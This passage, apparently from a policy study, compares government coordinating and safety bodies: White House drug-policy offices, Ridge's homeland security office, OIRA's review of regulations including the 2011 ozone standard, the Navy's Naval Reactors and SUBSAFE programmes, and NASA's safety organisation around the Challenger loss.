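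The commission's preferred remedy was to merge all the main drug programmes, including law enforcement, into a single agency whose director would report to the president. If the government did not want that, it suggested keeping the Special Action Office and giving it detailed authority over programmes in addition to its budget powers. The commission therefore did not think budget review was enough, about a year after Congress had granted it.

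A dispute in 1974 suggests how much influence the office had lost. On 18 July the Pentagon suspended the urine tests that Jaffe had introduced. DuPont's office strongly opposed the decision, since the latest figures showed drug use in the forces rising again, but could not prevent it. The Pentagon had other reasons to stop, because soldiers had been challenging compulsory testing in court, and Nixon was three weeks from resigning. Still, in 1971 the office had got the Pentagon to build a worldwide testing programme.

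The second dispute was with the White House budget office, which proposed $210 million for the National Institute on Drug Abuse in the 1976 budget year. DuPont wanted $306 million, because hospitals were treating 66 per cent more heroin emergencies than a year earlier and 30 states had waiting lists for treatment. His legal power to modify departments' requests was little help against the budget office, which acts for the president and decides how much of each request to keep.

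DuPont formally determined that the lower figure would damage the programme and wrote to President Ford in December. He also asked for a new four-year office to replace his own. Although he had written directly to the president, the president's staff still wrote the covering memorandum, which introduced his papers as an "anguished cry" from a man afraid that drug treatment would be banished to the "wasteland" of the health department.

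### The cabinet-government objection

Ford's advisers thought such an office weakened the departments. Kenneth Cole, the head of the domestic policy staff, recommended a committee under the attorney general and the health secretary, which would put "the Cabinet out front on a substantive issue where it belongs". The budget office argued that the government had already made the main decisions about treatment. There was also a political risk, according to the memorandum, because too many drug initiatives from Ford himself would remind people of Nixon. The White House chose the committee in January 1975, and the Special Action Office expired that June.

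Congress tried to revive Nixon's drug abuse office in 1976 as the Office of Drug Abuse Policy, which could make recommendations but could not review budgets. Ford signed the bill because it also authorised money for treatment. In *Statement by the President*, Ford (1976) objected that the office would "detract from strong Cabinet management" and said he would not ask Congress to fund it. Carter appointed Bourne to run the office, and Bourne started in June 1977. A month later Carter proposed abolishing the office, and it was gone by the following March. Bourne stayed on as a presidential assistant.

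Ronald Reagan made much the same objection in January 1983, when he refused to sign a crime bill because it would have created an office to direct all federal drug policy, including policing. He said that another layer of bureaucracy would cause friction, disrupt law enforcement and possibly threaten the integrity of criminal investigations.

The objection to White House coordinators has three parts. A secretary who answers to Congress for a programme should also control it, and a coordinator placed above the secretary blurs that responsibility. Where departments overlap, their heads can settle matters in a committee. And if every important problem got a White House office, there would be far too many.

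Supporters of a drug czar mostly conceded that the office did not fit the cabinet system. They replied that the drug problem was unusually large and involved an unusual number of agencies, and that presidents had repeatedly tried committees without success. The 1972 act, for example, had created a Strategy Council of department heads, but nobody had the job of making sure departments followed its strategy. Supporters believed that only an office with direct access to the president, budget review and some influence over operations could do that. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, partly agreed. In June 1983 it found that divided authority had inefficiency and conflict "built in" and recommended making one person clearly responsible for overseeing drug enforcement.

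The committees' record does not settle the argument. Ford's advisers used Nixon's cabinet committee on foreign drug supply as their model and judged it quite successful. But Krogh was its executive director, so it may have succeeded because it was run by an aide with access to the president, rather than because it was a committee. A later group of agency chiefs was praised for resolving conflicts, though observers still complained of rivalry between Customs and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which Nixon had created in 1973 by merging most of the drug police.

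Some career officials told Hogan that no formal office could do what its supporters hoped. They thought coordination needed a president with a lasting interest in the problem and one senior aide who could watch the agencies and bring him the important conflicts. Ford's response to the 1976 law partly supports their view, because Congress created an office and he left it empty. But nobody can guarantee a president's lasting interest, and the supporters' best argument for a statute was that it would at least keep an office in place until a president wanted to use it.

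### Budget certification and the Pentagon

The supporters won in 1988, when Reagan signed a law that created the Office of National Drug Control Policy. The office covers law enforcement as well as treatment, which ended the exclusion of law enforcement that the Justice Department had argued for in 1971. The Senate must confirm its director. In a review called certification, departments show the director their proposed drug budgets before the president settles his request to Congress, and the director states in writing whether each one is adequate for the national drug strategy.

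In 1997 the director, retired general Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget because he thought it was too small. This was a bold challenge to the government's largest department, but refusing to certify a budget does not move any money. The president and his budget office still decide what to request, and Congress decides what to spend. A refusal mainly forces the president to notice a quiet disagreement between officials, so the power is more useful to a director whom the president is inclined to support.

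A director can use it to show that a department is spending too little on drug control, but it is much less useful when the department has enough money and spends it badly, or when two agencies are fighting over who should make an arrest.

The 1988 office has at least lasted through several presidencies, which none of its predecessors did. The White House had no drug office between June 1975 and 1977, and for most of the next decade a small policy unit did the work, so DuPont was not quite right when he told the 2018 panel that there had been one ever since Nixon's.

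### Ridge's Office of Homeland Security

Tom Ridge's position after the attacks of September 2001 was closer to Krogh's than to McCaffrey's. George W. Bush had chosen him personally and he worked in the White House, so he had access. But the order that created his Office of Homeland Security told him to coordinate the departments and did not let him command them. (The Super Intelligence Force began in 2026 with a similar imbalance.)

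Ridge had to coordinate agencies that belonged to different departments. The Customs Service was part of the Treasury, the Border Patrol part of the Justice Department and the Coast Guard part of the Transportation Department. If he wanted the three to share a plan for a port or a border crossing, he had to persuade three cabinet members or ask Bush to intervene.

In June 2002, Bush proposed instead to combine these agencies and many others in a Department of Homeland Security. Congress approved the merger that November, and Ridge became the department's first secretary. The 1973 commission had recommended the same remedy for drugs. A merger lets the person in charge issue orders, and it gives Congress someone who must testify, which Ridge had at first declined to do.

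The Drug Enforcement Administration is a reason for caution about mergers. Nixon created it to end the feuding among drug enforcement agencies, but Customs remained outside and kept feuding with the new agency. Ridge faced a similar problem when the FBI and the CIA stayed out of his department. He now had to deal with them as the head of a rival organisation, with its own budget and staff to defend.

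## The White House office that reviews regulations

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, or OIRA, has lasted far longer than Byrnes's office or Nixon's. It is part of the White House budget office, and most federal agencies cannot issue an important regulation until it has reviewed the draft. OIRA has held this clearance power since 1981, under presidents of both parties.

A regulation, such as a limit on a pollutant, is a rule with the force of law that an agency writes under powers Congress has given it. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. OIRA reviews the draft before each publication.

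Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which gave it duties over how agencies collect and use information. Ronald Reagan gave it the power to review regulations in February 1981 through Executive Order 12291, which required most agencies to send their rules to OIRA before publishing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Review of Agency Rulemaking*, Richard Nixon had earlier made agencies circulate proposed environmental and safety rules within the government for comment, and Jimmy Carter had expanded presidential review. Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton issued in 1993, now governs the process.

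OIRA's access to the president is indirect. Its Senate-confirmed administrator works under the director of the budget office, who reports to the president.

### How a review works

OIRA reviews only "significant" rules, and it decides which rules those are. An agency sends in a list of its planned rules, and an OIRA analyst normally has ten business days to say which are significant. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or do material harm to an industry, jobs, public health or the environment. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's work, changes the cost of benefit or loan programmes, or raises novel legal or policy issues. The last test could cover almost anything the White House cares about. Most rules about military or foreign affairs are exempt.

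*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) explains the next steps to agencies new to the process. The agency submits a complete draft, with an analysis of costs and benefits where the order requires one. OIRA sends the draft to other departments and White House offices and collects their objections. During the review, all agencies must send any comments on the draft through OIRA.

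The review should take no more than 90 days. The order allows an extension "once by no more than 30 calendar days" with the budget director's written approval "and" at the agency head's request. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) takes this to mean a maximum of 120 days. Another reading is that the "and" introduces a separate extension, for which the agency head may request as much time as she likes. That would make the limit easy to avoid, because an agency head who needs the White House's goodwill will find it hard to refuse if someone there suggests that she ask.

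It is similarly unclear what happens when the time runs out. According to the Center for Effective Government's summary of the order, an agency may publish its rule if 90 days pass without a response. Under Clark's guidance, however, an agency may publish a significant rule only after OIRA has concluded its review. Some reviews have lasted more than a year, so agencies have evidently not felt free to publish when the deadline passed.

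Most reviews end with OIRA approving the draft, either as it stands or after the agency changes it. The agency can also withdraw the draft. If OIRA will not approve it, the administrator can send it back with a return letter explaining why. The reasons may be weak analysis, a conflict with another law or order, or a poor fit with the president's priorities. Return letters are generally public, and Clark describes them as a last resort when internal discussions have failed.

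Before that point, officials who cannot agree take the dispute to their superiors, which people in the process call "elevation." A dispute can reach the president, as one did in 2011.

### The 2011 ozone standard

Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog and damages the lungs. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited it to 75 parts per billion in outdoor air. Environmentalists thought this was too high, and in January 2010 the agency proposed a limit between 60 and 70, according to Winston & Strawn's *Obama Requests That EPA Administrator Withdraw Proposed New Ozone NAAQS* (2011). The EPA sent OIRA the final draft on 11 July 2011.

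OMB's *Meeting Record* (2011) for 16 August shows that the heads of the main oil, chemical and manufacturing lobbies met OIRA's administrator, Cass Sunstein, and Barack Obama's chief of staff, William Daley. OMB's record of a second meeting shows that the two men also met the American Lung Association, the Sierra Club and other health and environmental groups that day. The chief of staff does not normally take part in the review of a regulation, so the decision had clearly moved well above OIRA.

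On 2 September Sunstein returned the draft to Lisa Jackson, the head of the EPA. "The President has instructed me to return this rule to you," wrote OIRA (2011), and the letter gave three reasons:

- The law did not require a new standard yet. The EPA would have to revisit the limit in 2013 anyway, and changing it twice would create needless uncertainty.
- The draft relied on a review of the science as of 2006, and a newer review was already under way.
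- The EPA had recently issued or proposed other rules that would reduce ozone, including one on pollution crossing state lines that it expected to prevent 13,000 to 34,000 deaths a year.

The third reason is the weakest, because progress on other rules does not show what level of ozone is safe. The second had some merit, but Legal Planet's *The Ozone Rule* (2011) pointed out that the letter contained no claim that newer evidence would support a higher limit. Keeping the 2008 standard also meant relying on even older science. The first reason depended on the EPA keeping to its schedule, but the agency did not set a new limit of 70 parts per billion until October 2015.

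The letter contained no objection to the rule's cost. Such an objection would have been unlawful because the Clean Air Act, as the letter acknowledged, forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets these standards. But in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *President Obama Withdraws Support of New Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2011), Obama stressed "reducing regulatory burdens and regulatory uncertainty" while the economy recovered, which makes it hard to believe that cost played no part.

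Congress had given the decision to the head of the EPA. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group of legal scholars who favour stronger regulation, argued that the choice therefore belonged to neither Sunstein nor Obama, and that Jackson should disobey or resign. It cited the EPA's estimate that leaving the old limit in place would cause up to 4,300 deaths a year. Jackson did neither, and the draft did not become a rule.

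OIRA had no authority to set the ozone limit and, according to the letter, was carrying out the president's decision. The review still mattered because it brought the draft to the White House before it became law, which let Obama stop it with a two-page letter. If Jackson had been able to publish the standard first, Obama would have needed a new rulemaking to undo it, with another proposal and another round of public comments, and would probably have faced a lawsuit.

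### How long reviews take

OIRA decided the ozone case in 53 days, but other drafts waited far longer for an answer. A proposed rule on silica, a dust that scars the lungs of construction workers and miners, stayed at OIRA for more than two and a half years, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark*.

The best evidence on delay comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. It asked a consultant, Curtis Copeland, to find out why reviews had slowed down. For his report, *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, Copeland (2013) analysed OIRA's records and interviewed senior officials from 11 departments and agencies, who spoke anonymously. The conference gave the averages in ACUS's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013):

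| Period | Average length of review |
|---|---|
| 1994–2011 | 50 days |
| 2012 | 79 days |
| First half of 2013 | 140 days |

The number of reviews that took more than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, which used Copeland's figures.

Some of the jump to 140 days came from OIRA clearing its backlog. A review counts towards the average only when it ends, so the average rises when the office finishes a batch of two-year-old cases and looks better while those cases stay open. Between May and September 2013, OIRA cut the number of reviews that had lasted more than a year from 51 to 27. Most of the backlog must have built up while the averages still looked healthy.

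The officials blamed some people in the White House who did not want costly or controversial rules to come out during the 2012 election campaign, slower comments from other departments, and a shortage of staff at OIRA. They also said that OIRA was reluctant to send return letters. A return letter would have given the agency and the public a reason, while leaving a rule under review gave critics no decision to attack.

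The official figures also leave out part of the wait. They count from when OIRA receives a complete draft, but people Copeland interviewed described earlier informal reviews that could last months or even years. Some drafts may have changed a good deal before the official review began. At a U.S. House hearing, a member pointed out that congressional auditors had described OIRA's influence at this informal stage as early as 2003. The conference advised that agencies, not OIRA, should decide when to submit a draft, and that OIRA should either explain any review that lasts more than 180 days or return the rule.

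This is good evidence that clearance can cause long delays, but they are not inevitable. Reviews averaged 50 days for 18 years under the same order that was in force when the backlog developed. The order did not change in 2012, so the backlog must have resulted from how the White House used it. The length of a review also does not show how much time was lost, because the agency may spend part of the review fixing a real mistake in the rule.

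More recent reviews seem closer to the old pattern, though the figures are less complete. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, counts 449 rules reviewed in 2025 and puts the typical review at about two and a half months. The institute campaigns against regulation, but its counts come from the government's database. *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump’s Regulatory Ambition*, from the research firm Capstone, found that reviews in Donald Trump's second term were slightly shorter on average than those in Joe Biden's first year.

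In October 2025 the budget office set much shorter deadlines for reviewing rules it wanted. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* reports that OIRA now has 28 days to review most actions that reduce regulation, and 14 days when the action concerns an existing rule that is unlawful on its face. The whole process was still not fast. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reported that agencies were missing the deadlines in Trump's agenda and that courts were repeatedly blocking his proposals.

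### Sunstein and Heinzerling on what the office does

Sunstein left OIRA in 2012. Sunstein (2013) defended it in the *Harvard Law Review* as an "information aggregator" that spends much of its time finding out what other parts of the government know. An air pollution rule may affect the electricity supply, for example, and the Energy Department will understand that better than the EPA does. He argued that costs and benefits are not the main issue for most rules, though the office's critics imagine a small group of economists striking down rules that fail a cost-benefit test.

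Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who had dealt with these reviews as head of the EPA's policy office, described a process that obscured who was making decisions and did not follow its own deadlines. An agency might learn that "the White House" objected to its rule but never find out whether the objection came from the president, an economist or a rival department.

The record on deadlines supports Heinzerling, at least for 2012 and 2013, and she also has a good case on secrecy. When a review ends, the government publishes the dates and one of a few standard outcomes, such as "Concluded with Change", which does not show who wanted the change. Under Clark's guidance, drafts and discussions under review stay inside the executive branch, and Congress does not get to see them. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) recommended more openness, but the budget office disagreed with most of its recommendations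 and said GAO had not shown a need for them.

Sunstein's description may still be accurate for most rules. The two of them were partly talking about different cases, since we can learn little from an ordinary rule that needs the Energy Department's comments about what happens when the president's advisers want to stop one. But an office could circulate drafts and collect comments without the power to delay or block a rule. Sunstein could reply that departments answer more seriously when the rule cannot go ahead without them. That is probably true, but the same requirement forces an agency to care about objections it considers wrong.

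### Independent agencies since 2025

For more than 40 years the review orders left out the independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Congress had set these agencies up to be partly independent of the president, often under commissioners whom he could dismiss only for misconduct or a similar cause.

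Trump ended the exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to OIRA, as other agencies do. The Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates remain exempt, but its regulation of banks is covered. The order also lets the budget director review and adjust how independent agencies spend their money.

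It was unclear at first what would happen to a commissioner who refused to comply. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on dismissing members of the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a precedent from 1935. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Although the case was not about OIRA, a commissioner who defies the review order now risks dismissal.

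The agencies are complying. At the end of August 2026, the SEC sent OIRA three significant proposals, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026). One would rescind the federal rule on shareholder proposals at companies' annual meetings. The commissioners vote only after OIRA has finished, so the White House can ask for changes before they take a public position. Goodwin adds that OIRA has typically reviewed the SEC's proposals in much less than 90 days. But the SEC's commissioners and the White House have mostly agreed so far, and a commission that disagreed with the president might wait longer.

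### Why the office has lasted

Presidents keep OIRA because it is useful to them whatever they want from the agencies. Reagan wanted fewer regulations, Obama wanted to choose when to issue expensive ones, and Trump has used the office to speed up repeals. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2016) brought together former heads of OIRA, and its report noted that presidents of both parties had sought central review for nearly half a century. Former heads could be expected to think well of their office, but presidents' actions support their account. OIRA's power to review regulations still rests on an executive order, and every president since Reagan has kept that power when he could have revoked it.

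Agencies also have few ways around OIRA. They can try to describe a rule as minor or issue informal guidance instead, but OIRA decides what is significant, and the process now covers guidance too. Jaffe needed Krogh to get him in to see Nixon, and Byrnes had to wait for a quarrel. But agencies need OIRA's approval even if its administrator never meets the president, and they sent it 500 to 700 rules a year for much of the period since 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*.

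The same design limits what OIRA can do about a danger that no agency is addressing. OIRA can hold back a rule only if an agency writes one. It can send a "prompt letter" suggesting that an agency look into a problem, but the agency does not have to write a rule in response.

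## Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear safety office

Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers. It designs them, writes their safety rules, trains the crews and decides when a new reactor may start. Unlike OIRA, it does not have to wait for other agencies. By its own account, it has never had a reactor accident.

### Rickover's two posts

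Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer, founded the office in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. The Navy owned the ships, but the civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled reactor development, so building a nuclear submarine required both. Rickover became dual-hatted, with a post in each organisation. The Navy assigned him to work with the commission, which put him in charge of its naval reactor branch while he kept his position in the Navy's shipbuilding bureau.

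Holding both posts protected Rickover, because neither organisation could remove him completely by itself. When an admiral refused him something, he could ask for it again as a commission official, and he could approve in one job a request he had made in the other. The commission post also won him allies in Congress, where a powerful joint committee oversaw atomic energy. In the early 1950s Navy selection boards twice passed him over for rear admiral, which would normally have forced him to retire. Senators held up other officers' promotions until the Navy reconsidered, and he got the rank in 1953.

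The arrangement also protected Rickover when he was wrong, because a superior with a good reason to overrule him faced the same obstacles as one who merely disliked him.

### Executive Order 12344

Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, as Rickover was leaving. By then the Department of Energy had taken over the commission's half of the work. The order, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces, turned much of Rickover's personal position into a job description:

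- One person heads the Navy's unit and the Energy Department's unit, and must have experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The director serves for eight years. The secretaries of energy and the Navy need the president's approval to appoint him, and they can end or extend his term only if both agree.
- A naval officer in the post is nominated for the rank of admiral, though a civilian may also hold it.
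- The director has direct access to both secretaries, and to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the reactors.
- He is responsible for each reactor from research and design to disposal, and for setting and enforcing the safety standards.

The chief executives in this case are the two secretaries, since the order gives the director no right to see the president. His formal position is lower than his access suggests. In the Navy he reports to the chief of naval operations, the service's senior officer. In the Energy Department he has reported since 1999 through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, but the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* preserves his direct access to the secretary. If one secretary will not act, he can lawfully take the matter to the other.

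The director serves eight years, the longest fixed term in the American armed forces, according to NASA's (2003) study of the office. He can outlast most of the officials who might want him to cut corners, and he will probably still be there when a reactor he approved needs its first repairs. The rule that both secretaries must agree protects him from one angry secretary, but probably not from a determined president, because both work for the president.

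In 1984, Congress passed a one-sentence provision that the order "shall remain in force until changed by law", which is now in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). A new president therefore cannot revoke the order on his own, whereas he could revoke the one behind OIRA's reviews.

### Control over crews and shipyards

The order gives the director "concurrence" in the selection and assignment of reactor operators, which is a clearance power over the Navy's personnel decisions. At least two of the office's senior engineers interview each officer who applies before the director interviews the candidate and decides. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that he still interviews hundreds of candidates himself, as Rickover did.

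The office also stations its own staff where the work is done. In 2003 it had about 380 staff at headquarters and 240 in field offices, with around 70 at each of its two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. Its shipyard representatives inspect work without warning on any of the three daily shifts and can immediately stop an unsafe operation. They report to headquarters rather than to the shipyard manager whose schedule they interrupt. The heads of the field offices talk privately with the director at least every two weeks.

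The director must personally authorise a new reactor to go critical, which means to sustain a chain reaction, and does so only after a headquarters team has examined the crew. A group oversees the reactor's tests, with members from the shipyard, the crew, the field office and the laboratory that designed the reactor. Its decisions must be unanimous, and each member can halt a test that looks unsafe. The director then supervises the first trials at sea. Houston led two such trials for new submarines in 2025.

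The examinations continue once the ship is in service. Every year a board of four to seven people spends two or three days on the ship. It gives written tests to the whole engineering department, questions selected sailors, reads the records and watches the crew deal with simulated emergencies. It reports separately to the ship's own commanders and to Naval Reactors, so a commander cannot keep a bad result from the director. Most operators must also requalify every two years.

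### How a loose wire reaches the director

Suppose a sailor on a submarine finds a loose wire on one of the reactor's instruments. The crew quickly gathers everyone involved to establish what happened, without assigning blame. They then write a report that sorts the causes into procedures, material, personnel and design, and proposes a remedy. Engineers at headquarters check whether the remedy would keep the fault from happening again. The report also goes to the director, and to other parts of the programme so that they can look for the same fault.

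Naval Reactors ranks problems as deficiencies, near misses and incidents. The wire would probably be a deficiency. If it had contributed to an incident, the captain would have to write to the director. The ship must also investigate faults too minor for a formal report, and the examining board later reviews how well it investigated them.

If the wire came loose because the connector is badly designed, one of the laboratories recommends a change and must record any dissenting opinion, with the reasons for rejecting it. The headquarters engineer responsible for the part drafts a reply and circulates it to every specialist who has to agree. The director gets a copy on pink paper at the same time and can put the reply on hold. If two sections still disagree, the dissenters write down their case and the director decides.

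This produces many reports about minor problems. In 1991 the General Accounting Office read more than 1,700 of some 12,000 reports from the programme's nine land-based prototype reactors. It found that most concerned trivial events, such as blown fuses and loose connections, and that the programme had reviewed them thoroughly. This is reassuring, because an office that hears only about serious events has reason to suspect that people are withholding others. But the auditors read reports from reactors on land, and crews at sea may behave differently when nobody from headquarters is nearby.

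### What the safety record covers

By mid-2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The programme then had 103 reactors. According to Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, the programme operated 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three moored training ships at the end of 2025. Each carrier has two reactors, so the fleet still has close to 100. At close to 100 reactor-years a year, the total by the end of 2025 would be roughly 7,600.

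The claim of no accidents covers only the reactors. Nuclear submarines have sunk, and the programme still has to clean up after its work. Houston put its environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, much of that for disused buildings and equipment.

Mueller and colleagues also claim that no member of the public has received a measurable dose of radiation from the programme's operations. They work for Naval Reactors, and its director approved their report, but earlier harbour surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency agreed with the Navy's results. Workers do receive some radiation, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, wrote that their exposure was significantly lower than in the Energy Department's programme as a whole.

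A record of 7,600 reactor-years without an accident is too short to prove that accidents are extremely unlikely. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, a common statistical rule puts its highest plausible rate, at 95 per cent confidence, at about 3/*n*. Here that is one accident in roughly 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 25 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The true rate may be far lower. Small faults happen often enough to learn from, which is a reason to look at how the office handles them.

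The Navy's reactor safety record is partly due to the reactors themselves. NASA pointed out that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly when something goes wrong, so the crew has time to act, while a failure on the Space Shuttle could become a catastrophe very quickly. But Naval Reactors chose to make its reactors respond slowly, which an office that only inspected finished reactors could not have done.

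### *Thresher*, *Scorpion* and the submarine safety programme

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines. USS *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 about 200 miles off New England, with 129 people on board. USS *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores on 22 May 1968, with 99 on board. Nobody has established for certain why *Scorpion* was lost.

A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed on *Thresher* and flooded the engine room. The submarine lost power and could not force enough water out of its ballast tanks to surface. The reactor's protective systems probably shut it down during the emergency, as designed, but a sinking submarine needs propulsion. A reactor can therefore meet its own safety standards and still leave the ship in danger. The record of no reactor accidents is accurate for *Thresher*, but it describes the loss narrowly.

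The Navy responded with a separate programme called SUBSAFE, which covers the systems that keep water out and let a submarine recover if it begins to flood. Sullivan (2003), the admiral in charge of ship design, told a House committee that his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A different office checks that each submarine meets them. *Scorpion* was lost five years after *Thresher*, but the Navy had not yet certified it under SUBSAFE.

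In Naval Reactors, the technical experts and the project managers all report to the same director. SUBSAFE instead gives its engineers technical authority, which is formal power over safety requirements, separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A manager overhauling a submarine can choose the cheapest repair, but only from the options the engineers have accepted as sound. If the manager of a new submarine and the design engineers cannot agree, the dispute can go up to an assistant secretary of the Navy.

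### What NASA found in 2002 and 2003

NASA began comparing its methods with the Navy's in August 2002 and looked first at SUBSAFE, the main subject of its interim report, NASA (2002). It paused the work when the Shuttle *Columbia* was lost in February 2003 and published its study of Naval Reactors that July.

The safety section was one of about 25 sections at headquarters and had no special veto. Any specialist whose agreement was needed could refuse it and force the dispute up to the director, a power that other organisations give to one safety office. The safety section analysed possible accidents and reviewed other engineers' proposals. Because it had no equipment of its own to deliver, it had little reason to trade safety for cost. The engineer who proposed a change remained responsible for its safety even after the safety section had agreed, since Naval Reactors did not want engineers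 to relax because somebody else was checking.

NASA also noted that when nobody objected to an important proposal, the office's managers had a duty to look for objections. Frank Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable making a far-reaching decision when he heard no differing opinions.

Naval Reactors set requirements that its engineers could meet, and it rarely allowed exceptions. NASA often set requirements as goals, expected some designs to miss them, and had the programme manager sign a waiver for each one that did. Waivers are useful if someone examines them carefully, but people can get used to signing them.

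The Navy's main contractors also faced less financial pressure. They were paid their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they could not earn more by finishing early.

In May 2003, 15 senior NASA managers attended a three-hour Naval Reactors seminar on the 1986 loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. Naval Reactors was giving the seminar for the 143rd time, and more than 5,000 of its people had taken it since 1996. NASA had no regular, compulsory course on safety decisions for its own project managers.

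A representative of Naval Reactors helped write the study's description of his own office and verified its accuracy, so that part of the evidence is not fully independent. NASA's team alone wrote the recommendations. The study also describes many practices at once and cannot show which of them prevented accidents. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*, Bowman (2003) explained his own programme's methods to Congress but declined to prescribe a solution for NASA.

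### The builder as regulator

Naval Reactors enforces safety rules on reactors that it designs and has to deliver. Congress rejected this combination of roles for civilian nuclear power in 1974, when it voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. A company now needs a licence from the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a power reactor, but the Navy does not. That regulator and its advisory committee review each new naval design, and NASA found no other regular outside check on the reactors' safety.

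Naval Reactors may not catch a mistake that its director shares. NASA's comparison listed several routes for taking a technical dispute on the Shuttle above the programme manager, but for Naval Reactors it listed only the director. The laboratories check each other's work and the engineers write their dissents, but these checks all depend on the director being willing to change his mind.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a separate regulator would know less, as the War Production Board knew less than the Army in 1942. The people who write the rules at Naval Reactors know why each part was designed as it was. They also have a stake in the results. NASA found that engineers considered themselves responsible for a decision for the rest of their careers, and the crews sleep near the reactor.

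This reply is convincing for Naval Reactors mainly because the office faces unusually little pressure to cut corners. It has one customer, no competitors and steady public money, including the $2.3 billion that the Department of Energy (2025) requested for the 2026 budget year. A company racing a rival could copy the organisation chart without getting these conditions. Critics of nuclear comparisons for AI make a related point about private developers, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

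Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to judge from outside. Most of the technical requirements are classified, as are the safety analyses that the civilian regulator reads, so the public has to rely on the programme's own summaries. Outsiders have sometimes been allowed to see more. In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office spent 14 months examining the laboratories and prototype reactors, with full access to people and records, and found "no significant deficiencies". That is strong evidence about those sites at that time, but it is more than 30 years old. Later praise from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is weaker evidence, because its 2003 letter relied on the programme's own annual reports and the NASA study.

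The office also depended on Rickover for 34 years, but it has now run for longer without him. The 1991 audit, NASA's study and more than half of the estimated reactor-years all came after he left in 1982. This is better evidence for the design than anything in the wartime or drug policy cases, where an office rarely outlived its first patron by long. The test is imperfect because the order requires directors to have experience in naval nuclear propulsion. Rickover's successors have therefore come from the system he built, which preserves its habits, including any bad ones that insiders can't see.

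Politics can still affect the succession when the director's term is fixed. Frank Caldwell became director in August 2015, according to Defense Daily, so his eight years were due to end in August 2023. The president nominated Houston in May 2023, but a senator was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated Pentagon policy on travel expenses. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reports that the Senate took about six months to confirm him. Caldwell stayed on until Houston could take over.

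## NASA's safety offices after Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the Space Shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Between the two accidents, it created a safety office whose head reported directly to the Administrator, NASA's chief executive. But the managers the office had to check still paid for most of the safety staff.

### Safety staff before *Challenger*

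*Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986 because the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape. The day before, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, had discussed the launch by teleconference with their manufacturer, Thiokol, but nobody had invited a safety engineer.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, was surprised to realise after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. They were also missing from the team that made the main decisions during the countdown. The commission called this "the silent safety program". NASA did have safety staff, but in weak positions:

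- At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency. One of his 20 staff spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.
- At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware.
- At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety staff reported to the managers who prepared the Shuttles for launch.
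- The Johnson Space Center had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware.

NASA's own records showed that O-ring problems were becoming more common before the *Challenger* accident. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, more than half of the flights had such a problem. Marshall's quality director admitted that the trend would have been obvious if his staff had put the figures together.

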